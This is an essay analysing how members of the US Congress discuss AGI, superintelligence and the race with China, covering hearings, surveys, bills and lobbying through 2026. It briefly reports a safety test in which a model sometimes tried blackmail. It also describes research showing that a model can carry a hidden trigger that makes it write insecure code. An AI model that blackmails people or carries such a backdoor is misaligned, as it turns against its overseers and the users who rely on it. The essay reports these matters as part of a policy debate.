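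Ritchie Torres was the clearest in describing AGI as the prize in the contest with China. He compared the contest to the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the 21st century. When he asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison, Clark replied that it was partly misleading, because private companies had created and were still building frontier AI.

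Clark nevertheless wanted to copy part of the Manhattan Project. He thought the United States should secure the energy and computing power it needed at home, and develop the most powerful systems under full government security protection as they became more sensitive. He questioned who should run the project but did not dispute that the result would be a strategic prize.

Torres then spent longer on electricity than he had on superintelligence. He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added a little over 50. He also criticised Republican plans to cut tax credits for clean energy. Clark estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. Torres's focus on electricity could reflect concern about a race to superintelligence, but it could also reflect a Democrat's existing support for clean energy and wish for another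 argument in its favour.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. He saw safety and speed as conflicting values and asked Clark whether getting safety right could make America lose the race. Clark said he had not seen a trade-off so far. He argued that people buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, and that customers would also prefer AI they could trust. Johnson said he wanted to believe this. Mahnken agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

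The comparison with cars works best for faults that harm the customer. A business may pay more for a model that doesn't invent facts, but it has less reason to pay for protection against a loss of control that would mostly hurt other people. Zvi thought Clark was right about current models but expected more real trade-offs later.

Dunn asked Clark whether the blackmail test should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Publishing the findings informs people of a problem but doesn't fix it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

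Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their advanced AI, and whether this would harm other countries even if the United States had made its own systems safe. She also asked whether a loss of control anywhere could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. If an accident in China could endanger Americans, winning the contest would not be enough to keep them safe. The United States would also have an interest in the safety of Chinese AI, and pressing China to hurry could make an accident more likely.

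Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, expected AI systems to be able to do their own research and development soon. Without mentioning AGI or superintelligence, he asked how the United States could benefit from this while denying it to China. He also asked what "red line" China must not cross. Beall put it at an AGI-level system able to build its own successors, and Moran agreed. Being first could matter because a country with such a system might improve its AI faster than its rivals could, but the country might also lose control of it. Clark added that nobody would want the next model designed by one that occasionally tried blackmail.

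### How the members used their time

Fourteen members, seven from each party, asked questions. Below, each member's main subject is the one that fills the most lines in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, counting the witnesses' answers but not the opening speeches.

| Member | Main subject | Also raised | Named AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (R-Michigan), chair | Chips | Skilled immigration | No |
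| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) | Chips | DeepSeek's answers and data storage; loss of control | Yes, in his opening speech |
| André Carson (D-Indiana) | Misuse, especially propaganda | None | No |
| Darin LaHood (R-Illinois) | State AI laws | None | No |
| Neal Dunn (R-Florida) | Loss of control | Mistakes Congress could make; Chinese military AI | Yes |
| Seth Moulton (D-Massachusetts) | Misuse, especially AI weapons | State AI laws | No |
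| Dusty Johnson (R-South Dakota) | Safety against speed | Data centres abroad | No |
| Ritchie Torres (D-New York) | Energy | Chips; superintelligence as a prize | Yes |
| Ashley Hinson (R-Iowa) | Chips and stolen technology | Anthropic's political connections | No |
| Shontel Brown (D-Ohio) | Jobs | None | No |
| Zach Nunn (R-Iowa) | Wide use of AI | Cyberattacks | No |
| Jill Tokuda (D-Hawaii) | Public funding and who pays for AI's costs | Loss of control | Yes |
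| Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Loss of control through automated research | Energy | No |
| Ro Khanna (D-California) | Jobs | Safety testing | No |

No member spent most of their time on AGI as a prize in the contest with China. Torres's exchange with Clark on the subject takes up about 2% of the question rounds, while loss of control takes up about 10%. Some classifications were hard to make. Krishnamoorthi gave nearly equal time to chips and DeepSeek, and Moran wanted both to keep automated research away from China and to make it safe.

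Krishnamoorthi was the only member who named AGI unprompted. Dunn and Torres spoke after Beall had discussed AGI and superintelligence, though neither was responding to a particular remark of his. Tokuda referred directly to Beall's testimony. Of these four, only Torres presented AGI or superintelligence mainly as something to win.

Moulton asked for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit how adversaries could use AI in extreme cases. He was thinking mainly of weapons, but Beall said the United States also needed to know what it wanted on superintelligence. Mahnken thought any such agreement was a long way off.

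The AI newsletter Transformer wrote that the hearing was mainly about beating China but included a serious discussion of safety. Zvi heard mostly stock phrases about democracy and winning, often with no explanation of what winning would involve. In both accounts, AGI was a secondary subject.

### Schmidt's case and the energy committee

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a stronger argument for a race to superintelligence on April 9. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025) records his testimony that some people expected human-level AI within three to four years and the industry believed superintelligence could arrive within a decade. He said it was "crucial that America get there first", and that he was much more worried about this than about Taiwan.

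Schmidt also explained why a short lead might be decisive. A rival six months behind can catch up if progress is slow, but if progress is extremely fast, the leader's advantage during those six months may be too large to overcome. The USCC's commissioners had not given this explanation when they proposed their AGI programme in 2024.

His own account of DeepSeek suggests the opposite. He said the company had unexpectedly caught up with some of the best models. He also described distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own on the answers, and said there was lots of evidence that Chinese developers had done this. If a follower can learn from the leader's product, faster progress by the leader also helps the follower. Schmidt's argument would be stronger for a system that its developer used only for its own research, because rivals could not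 collect its answers.

The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, called the hearing after listening to Schmidt talk about a book on AI he had written with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. But none of the first 36 members to question the witnesses said "AGI" or "superintelligence". They mostly asked about electricity, which Schmidt had called the industry's most important need. He thought American data centres would probably require another 29 gigawatts by 2027, about the output of 29 typical nuclear plants.

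Members used the race with China to support policies their parties already favoured. Republicans wanted more natural gas and fewer permit delays. Democrats wanted to keep tax credits for clean energy and opposed President Trump's tariffs, which they said would make data centres more expensive. Guthrie wanted the parties to agree on an energy policy that would survive a change of majority. None of these arguments depends on AGI, because ordinary AI also needs data centres and power.

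Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, asked what would count as winning, which most of his colleagues had not asked. He said the Manhattan Project had aimed at a bomb, and he wanted to know the goal in AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, answered that AI could help the economy, speed up science and serve as a weapon. Bentz then asked for an argument that would persuade the public to set aside environmental rules and other obstacles.

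Wang warned that China could use AI to spread its ideology, invade other countries and, over time, effectively take over the world. After another witness spoke about keeping the lead in algorithms and chips, Bentz said the goal was "not as clear as I would like". Schmidt replied that within five to ten years every American would carry the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone, and asked what would happen if it was a Chinese one. His answer did little to clarify the goal. An AI that clever might count as AGI, but he was worried about which country's AI Americans would widely use.

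### The Senate's hearings

The Senate Commerce Committee held two hearings on the same theme. On May 8, Altman appeared with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. Altman expected the cost of AI to fall eventually towards the cost of the energy it used. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that the race would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. By that measure, the United States could lose even if an American company built AGI first.

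On September 10, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, discussed the administration's AI Action Plan with one of the committee's subcommittees. The plan has sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and it calls for exporting American AI to allies. Cruz used the event to promote a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Someone could support the bill as a way to compete on innovation and wide use of AI without believing that AGI is near.

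### Building AGI and losing the growth

A week later, a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AGI more directly in *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Oversight Committee, 2025). The chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened by noting that some experts expected AGI or the "singularity" within a few years, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. The singularity usually means a point at which AI builds its own successors and people can no longer predict what follows.

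Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". A few minutes later, Burlison compared AI to a tractor, which lets one farmer do the work of many. The two ideas lead to different policies, because the machine Good described would far exceed human intelligence, while a tractor still needs a farmer.

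Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, told members that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build AGI and superintelligence. He expected AI to start building its own successors within the decade. He predicted that before then AI would, for a time, be able to prove new theorems but still struggle with things people find trivial, which is close to how AI performed in late 2026.

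Mace later asked what would happen if the United States failed to outpace China. Hammond replied that America had moved from industry into services such as law, finance and entertainment over the past 40 years. He said AI could make those services much cheaper, while China still had the factories. He could imagine Americans building AGI but China using it in its factories and gaining the economic growth.

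Hammond's scenario depends on how quickly AGI could change the physical world. If AGI could design robots and factories that American companies built within a few years, having it first might soon let the United States overcome China's advantage in manufacturing. If new factories still took many years, China could buy, copy or reproduce the technology in the meantime. Hammond expected robots to remain worse than people at some physical tasks for many years. His scenario also fits Luong's account of China's strategy.

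Hammond still took AGI seriously. He wanted the government to monitor the most advanced models, invest in ways to control them, and keep China from getting the best chips. He thought a country's power would increasingly depend on its share of the world's computing resources, and that chip controls would give the United States time to adapt.

### The bills on chips and Chinese models

Moolenaar told the House Select Committee on the CCP that he had introduced the Chip Security Act with many others. The bill would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require companies to alert the government when they learned that someone had diverted chips. Hammond told the House Oversight Committee that smugglers buy chips through firms in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that officials have little idea where a chip ends up once it has left the seller. Under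 the bill, a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia could be traced if it turned up in China.

The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, deals with legal chip sales. As Hammond described it, a manufacturer would have to offer chips to American companies before selling them to China. He called this "the least we could do". The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final act.

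Chinese companies may also be able to get around limits on chip exports by renting time on restricted chips in other countries through a cloud service. Beall urged Congress to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which members had first introduced in the previous Congress. He also wanted Congress to decide when a model was too dangerous for its developer to publish, since Chinese companies can download an open American model and run it on chips they already have.

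On the day of the June hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi's main argument was that DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China. Zvi noted that an agency could download the model and run it on its own computers without sending data to China.

Clark gave a better reason for caution about downloaded models. Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain word or phrase triggers harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this. A ban would spare agencies this testing, but it would also stop them from using safe Chinese models.

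Neither sponsor cited AGI as a reason for these two bills at the hearing. Moolenaar talked about smuggling, surveillance and the Chinese military. Krishnamoorthi talked about data and national security, and though he discussed AGI in the same speech, he connected it to his AGI Safety Act. The link between chips and AGI came mainly from witnesses. Clark wanted export controls to stop the spread of "powerful AI", and Beall and Hammond supported the controls and also warned about superintelligence.

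A sponsor's reason for a law matters when Congress decides which chips to restrict, even though the law can work the same way whatever the reason. Moolenaar mentioned the argument that keeping American chips out of China could limit the spread of American technology. That argument may persuade someone who measures success by market share. Zvi argued that it matters who uses a chip, not who made it. Hammond warned that approved sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip weaker than the company's best, could roughly double China's capacity to run advanced AI. Such sales would be a serious mistake if the United States is racing China to AGI, even though they would count as a success in a contest for customers.

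### What would settle the question

At the hearings, members seemed to see the contest with China more as a broad one for economic and military power than as a race to AGI. They asked more often about inputs such as chips and electricity than about the system these might produce, and they used the same arguments whether or not they mentioned AGI. Schmidt and Torres believed in a race to superintelligence, but few members took up the idea.

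Questions about chips and power do not show that a member has given up on AGI as a goal, since anyone racing to AGI would want both. Some members may also avoid the term because it sounds like science fiction. Their choices would be better evidence in cases where the contests conflict.

One such case would be the sale of chips to a Chinese online retailer with no military ties. A member worried about the Chinese army might allow it, but a member worried about AGI would object if the retailer was using its chips to train very large models. Another would be a model that an American company used only for its own research. It would add nothing to American exports but could be the most important system in a race to AGI. Members who asked about such models, as Moran did about automated research, would be treating AGI as part of the contest.

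China's use of its own chips would be just as important. It would support Torres's view of the race if leading Chinese companies moved a growing share of their scarce computing power from serving customers to automating AI research, and Luong's if they mostly used it to run models for factories, phones and public services. Clark told Moran that American intelligence agencies urgently needed the resources to find out how advanced Chinese systems were and whether they could do AI research. Schmidt had also told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the government should first understand, at the secret and top secret level, what China was doing.

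## How many members of Congress take AGI seriously

Four of the 14 questioners at the June 2025 hearing on China mentioned AGI or superintelligence, but the hearing's subject was AI, so it is a poor guide to Congress as a whole. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey published on LessWrong on January 16, 2026, is the most direct attempt to count the members of both chambers who take AGI seriously.

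### The January 2026 survey

The survey used one language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The survey plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Repeating the survey would cost about $300.

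The scoring instructions defined existential risk as danger to humanity, not just to the United States, so that fear of China would not count as fear of extinction. On the China scale, members scored 0 if they never mentioned the country, and 100 if they gave it as their only reason for a position on AI and called the race a serious concern.

The author concluded that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and saw no clear party split among them. The graph for existential risk looked mostly like noise, although most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, whom the author left off the graphs.

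The published list names seven senators and 14 representatives. These 21 members are about 4% of the 535 in Congress, or 5.5% if the 151 members without quotations are excluded. Ten are Republicans, ten are Democrats, and one, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, is an independent. The table groups them by the concern the author attributed to each.

| Main concern | Republicans | Democrats and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
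| AI's dangers | Hawley, Nathaniel Moran | Beyer, Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz |
| AI's dangers, but only somewhat or perhaps | Crenshaw, Rounds | Murphy |
| Mostly winning the AI race | Westerman | Slotkin |
| Only losing the race to China | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts | None |

The list includes 11 members on the Democratic side and ten Republicans, but their reasons for taking AGI seriously differ. Nine of the 11 are clearly worried about AI's dangers, compared with two of the Republicans. All five members who care only about losing to China are Republicans. Members on the list could therefore vote on opposite sides of the same bill. Because a testing requirement could slow companies down, a member who wants America to reach AGI first might oppose it, while a member who fears AGI might support it.

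The author also suggested that members who understand the technology fear it. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is studying for a master's in machine learning. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, is not on the list.

### Names that may not belong on the list

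Only three of the quotations printed beside the names use the term AGI. They come from Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who said that AGI might be the finish line in the race with China. A few others express the idea without using the term. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects new species more intelligent than people to appear within our lifetime, and Sanders said the fear of AI running the world was no longer so outrageous.

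Other quotations show only that a member thinks AI is important. Eric Burlison called it likely to be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which could be true even if AI never matched people at most tasks. Brett Guthrie compared winning in AI to having the world's reserve currency. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, thought AI raised some of the same questions as nuclear weapons, such as who should use it and under what rules. The only evidence cited for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, was a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who warns that superintelligence would kill everyone. The fact that they talked doesn't show that Crenshaw agrees with him.

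A member may belong on the list even if his printed quotation is weak. Burlison had also quoted I. J. Good on the "intelligence explosion" at a hearing, and Rounds, whose printed quotation is about engineered pandemics, had introduced the bill for an AGI steering committee. The author also published a separate file of everything Claude had collected, so the scores are based on more than the printed quotations. Guthrie's inclusion is harder to justify. He chaired the April 2025 energy hearing, where members mostly asked about electricity.

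### Members the survey missed

Ritchie Torres is the clearest omission. He had described superintelligence as the prize in the contest with China, a stronger statement than most on the list. The list also omits Mazie Hirono, who had told Altman in 2023 that AGI could bring major harms, and Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who had joined Rounds in the Senate roadmap's call to study AGI.

The silence of the 151 members without quotations is hard to interpret. A member of the Agriculture Committee may have firm views on superintelligence but no occasion to express them, and a member who thinks the idea is nonsense may see no reason to say so. The number of members counted as silent also depends on how much evidence a researcher requires. In a later survey, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur found enough material to classify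 only 256 members, whereas Claude had found substantial quotations from about 384.

Some of the error comes from the scoring, because language models are unreliable at placing people on a numerical scale. The author called the scores noisy, though with "much more signal than noise". To reduce the noise, the author averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each, instead of taking a single answer. If the model gave a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the member would get 66. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it cannot correct for a missing speech or a vague question.

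The author checked every quotation in the post and some of the scores, but did not have a second model or person repeat the whole process. A reader suggested doing so, and the author agreed it would be useful. Another reader, who had recently started working in politics, warned that the survey measured what members say in public. Politicians can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse.

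One test of the list is whether the people on it later acted on advanced AI. Hawley and Blumenthal kept pressing for a vote on S. 2938, and in September 2026 Solender reported that Lieu was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran to require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems. All four are on the list, as is Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence that month. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names his partner on the bill as Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Casar is not on the list. The list was a good guide to who would lead on the issue, but several of those leaders had already introduced bills by January and were easy to find.

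Some of the survey's errors raise the count and others lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. But even if every name on it were correct and it had missed as many members as it found, the total would be 42, or about 8% of Congress. Members who had publicly taken AGI seriously were almost certainly a small minority in January 2026.

### A survey that found a party split

Mathur used members' public statements and the bills they had proposed to sort them into those generally critical of AI, those generally positive about it and those with mixed views. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

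This is consistent with the January survey. A Republican who expects superintelligence to decide the contest with China, and wants fewer rules so that America wins, would count as taking AGI seriously in one survey and as positive about AI in the other. A Democrat who objects to data centres' electricity use could be critical of AI without having considered AGI.

Mathur also emailed members to ask whether she had classified them correctly, which the January survey did not do. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. She moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff objected. One was Dave Min, who followed his warning of a revolution with a statement to NOTUS that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Such corrections can fix mistakes, but they also let an office choose the label it prefers. Only one Democrat classified as positive objected, which suggests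 that many Democrats did not want to look hostile to AI.

### Counting words in hearings

Counting how often members say "AGI" or "superintelligence" each year would avoid judging what they believe, but no one appears to have published such a count. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in congressional documents. In the Congress of 2019 and 2020, 173 pieces of legislation dealt with or mentioned AI, and mentions across legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports were more than triple those in the previous Congress.

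That kind of count would work badly for AGI. Its rules leave out abbreviations, so it would miss everyone who said "AGI" instead of the full term. It also counts each event once, however many people mention the subject, so the June 2025 hearing would count the same as a hearing where one member used the term in passing.

Researchers have since built better datasets. *CoCoHD* (2024) contains 32,697 hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2024, so it can show whether mentions of AGI rose after ChatGPT came out. *C-QUERI* (2025) covers 16,130 hearings and separates members' questions from witnesses' answers. Without that separation, a long speech by an AI executive would look like congressional interest. But the *C-QUERI* transcripts were collected in April 2022, before ChatGPT, so someone would have to apply the method to newer hearings. *C-QUERI* also reports that official transcripts can appear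 after long delays and that the accompanying records sometimes omit members who attended.

Even a perfect count of members who mention "AGI" or "superintelligence" would include some who mention AGI only to dismiss it. It would also miss Nathaniel Moran's questions in June 2025 about AI that does its own research, because he used neither term.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed transcripts of the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped short passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI serves American values. She did not count how many senators held each belief or how many mentioned AGI.

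Leach found that senators often repeated witnesses' claims without the qualifications. For example, Altman told them that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If members pick up their language from witnesses, more talk of AGI could partly reflect whom committees invite rather than what members believe.

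Leach's account of what senators wanted to do is less convincing. She argued that Blumenthal's belief that AI is inevitable left him unwilling to consider rules that would slow its development or limit the companies' power. But he and Hawley proposed their licensing framework soon after the hearing she quoted.

### What cosponsors show

Sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill is a stronger signal than making a remark, because it ties a member to a specific text. By this measure, there was very little support for dealing with superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the testing bill, lists support from Missouri (Hawley), Connecticut (Blumenthal) and Tennessee (Blackburn), or three senators out of 100. The bill is before the Commerce Committee, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

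Cosponsorship is an imperfect measure of belief in AGI. A senator could fear superintelligence but object to the bill's fines, and another could cosponsor it to protect jobs and civil liberties. Blackburn is not on the January list.

### The letter of May 2026

On May 13, 2026, 35 members of the House (8%) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about the newest frontier models. The letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) lists 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, although Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported 32 signatories. Only five of the 35 (Beyer, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) are on the January list.

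Anthropic had announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% were still unpatched at the time. The members wanted a plan for handling large numbers of such discoveries, and early access to the models for people who defend important software.

In their sixth request, the members asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in what frontier models can do, including in AI research and "successor model development". This monitoring would help the government notice if AI began to speed up its own development. They also asked for prompt briefings to Congress when a new ability affected national security.

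The letter is good evidence that concern about frontier models had spread in both parties, well beyond the members on the January list, but it does not show that 35 members believe in AGI. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the members asked officials to plan for emergencies involving theft, unauthorised access and rival models, not a model that escapes its operators. They wrote that agencies should be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". That wording allowed sceptics to sign alongside Foster and Lieu, and probably helped to attract so many signatures.

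### The roundtable of April 2026

A House Oversight subcommittee had held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" the month before. Newsday quoted members whose worries were very different. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal employees might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic fakes. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy consumption.

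Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill people, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

Of the eight members quoted, only Burlison is on the January list. He compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Crane, who is not on the list, asked the most direct question about extinction. His question does not show that he expects extinction, and reporters tend to pick out the most striking remarks. But it shows that a member with no earlier record on the subject can raise it once a new model makes the news, which no one could have predicted from a count made three months earlier.

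### What a sound measurement would need

The January survey combined several questions in its score for being "AGI-pilled". A member might think AGI is possible but 50 years away, or expect it within five years and welcome it. A better study would start by recording separately whether each member thinks AGI is plausible, how soon they expect it, whether they think it would be dangerous, and what they think Congress should do about it.

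They would also need a fixed body of evidence for every member, such as all hearing questions, floor speeches, letters and bills from the same two years. Two people could classify each statement independently, without seeing the member's name or party, and publish how often they agreed. The results should show how many chances each member had to speak about AI, so that someone who never sat on a relevant committee would not look like a sceptic. Repeating the study each year with the same rules would show whether opinion was changing.

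Members' public statements may still differ from what they believe. A confidential questionnaire could give a better picture if enough members answered. But only 48 of the 256 members Mathur classified gave an interview or a statement, so a questionnaire might also get few replies, and those who reply may be the ones who care most about AI. Votes would be a more rigorous test, but there were few to use.

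## Whether concern about superintelligence becomes law

Congress voted on few AI measures from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the furthest stage each of the main measures had reached by the end of 2025.

| View | Measure | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | USCC's programme to build AGI (2024) | Recommendation |
| Danger | Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing framework (2023) | Outline |
| Danger | Romney's S. 5616 (2024) | Introduction; expired |
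| Danger | AGI Safety Act (2025) | Announcement, without a text |
| Danger | S. 2938, the testing bill (2025) | Introduction |
| Study | Senate roadmap's request to define AGI (2024) | Recommendation |
| Study | Pentagon steering committee (2025) | Law, inside the defence act |
| Present harms | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Law |
| Present harms | Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Senate passage; expired |
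| Present harms | AI LEAD Act, GUARD Act and the bill on layoffs (2025) | Introduction |
| China | GAIN AI Act (2025) | Senate passage, inside the defence bill; dropped |
| China | Chip Security Act and No Adversarial AI Act (2025) | Introduction |
| China | S. 321 and H.R. 1122 (2025) | Introduction |
| China | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | House passage; removed by the Senate |

The ban on state laws is listed under China because Cruz defended it as a way to win the race. The two numbered China bills would go further than limits on chips. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), Hawley's S. 321 would stop American developers from advancing AI within China and ban trade in AI technology between the two countries. H.R. 1122 would have the president control exports of certain important technology, including AI, to China.

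Neither of the two measures that became law places a duty on developers of frontier models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act binds websites and people who publish sexual images, and the section on the steering committee binds Pentagon officials. Bills that would have made developers submit to tests or pay damages did not advance past introduction, whether their sponsors were worried about superintelligence or about teenagers. The USCC's programme to develop AGI does not appear to have been introduced as a bill.

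The GUARD Act is a partial exception, since it would put duties on AI companies and cleared a Senate committee in April 2026. Unlike a bill to test every frontier model, it had a narrow scope and the support of grieving families.

### Why the testing bills stalled

Romney's bill came too late in the congressional term to pass. The lack of an earlier testing bill is harder to explain, because Hawley and Blumenthal had published their framework in September 2023, when Democrats controlled both the Senate and the White House.

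Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer, who did much of the Senate's work on AI in private. In June 2023, before the forums began, they had objected to his off-the-record meetings. But open sessions might not have produced a bill either. Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned its witnesses in public, and he and Hawley still took two years to turn their framework into S. 2938.

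The U.S. Senate record lists no action on S. 2938 after its referral to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. Cruz, the committee's chair, opposes broad AI regulation. He was still willing to discuss AI safety, and by September 2026 he was working on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who leads the Senate majority. The choice of committee helps explain why S. 2938 stalled, but not why every other bill did.

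*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. According to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. In the Senate, Majority Whip John Barrasso of Wyoming said he did not see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The article also reported that several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

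The Senate's 60-vote threshold is unlikely to be the main reason no testing bill has come up for a vote there, since the House needs only a simple majority and did not vote on one either. The threshold may still give Senate leaders a reason not to spend floor time on a bill that lacks support from both parties. Cruz said of a possible committee markup that the question was "do we get bipartisan agreement?"

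In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Republican leaders had little reason to schedule a difficult vote on a bill he might veto.

Trump's administration was less hostile to oversight than his posts suggest. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before which officials had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and trying to override state safety laws. In June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in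 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

Trump seems to have objected more to Congress writing the rules than to the government checking models. The administration's informal reviews may also have made a law look less urgent. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing "some of this informally" and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". Informal reviews are easier to weaken or abandon than a statute, and outsiders have trouble judging them. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that more than two dozen safety advocates had asked the White House to release information about its voluntary framework.

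The evidence on industry lobbying is mixed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026, industry, civil society and labour groups opposed a bipartisan draft from Obernolte and Trahan. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".

A company can ask for a law and still try to weaken it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. This one journalist's reading suggests that companies were competing over what a law would contain, but it does not show that lobbying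 stopped S. 2938.

### The price of a national rule

People who all wanted Congress to act disagreed about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

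Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, had a similar reaction. According to ArcaMax, he praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". In September, many organisations made the same demand in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and they opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

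By then, a federal override would have affected more state laws. California's governor had just signed a law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another creating a register of AI auditors. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

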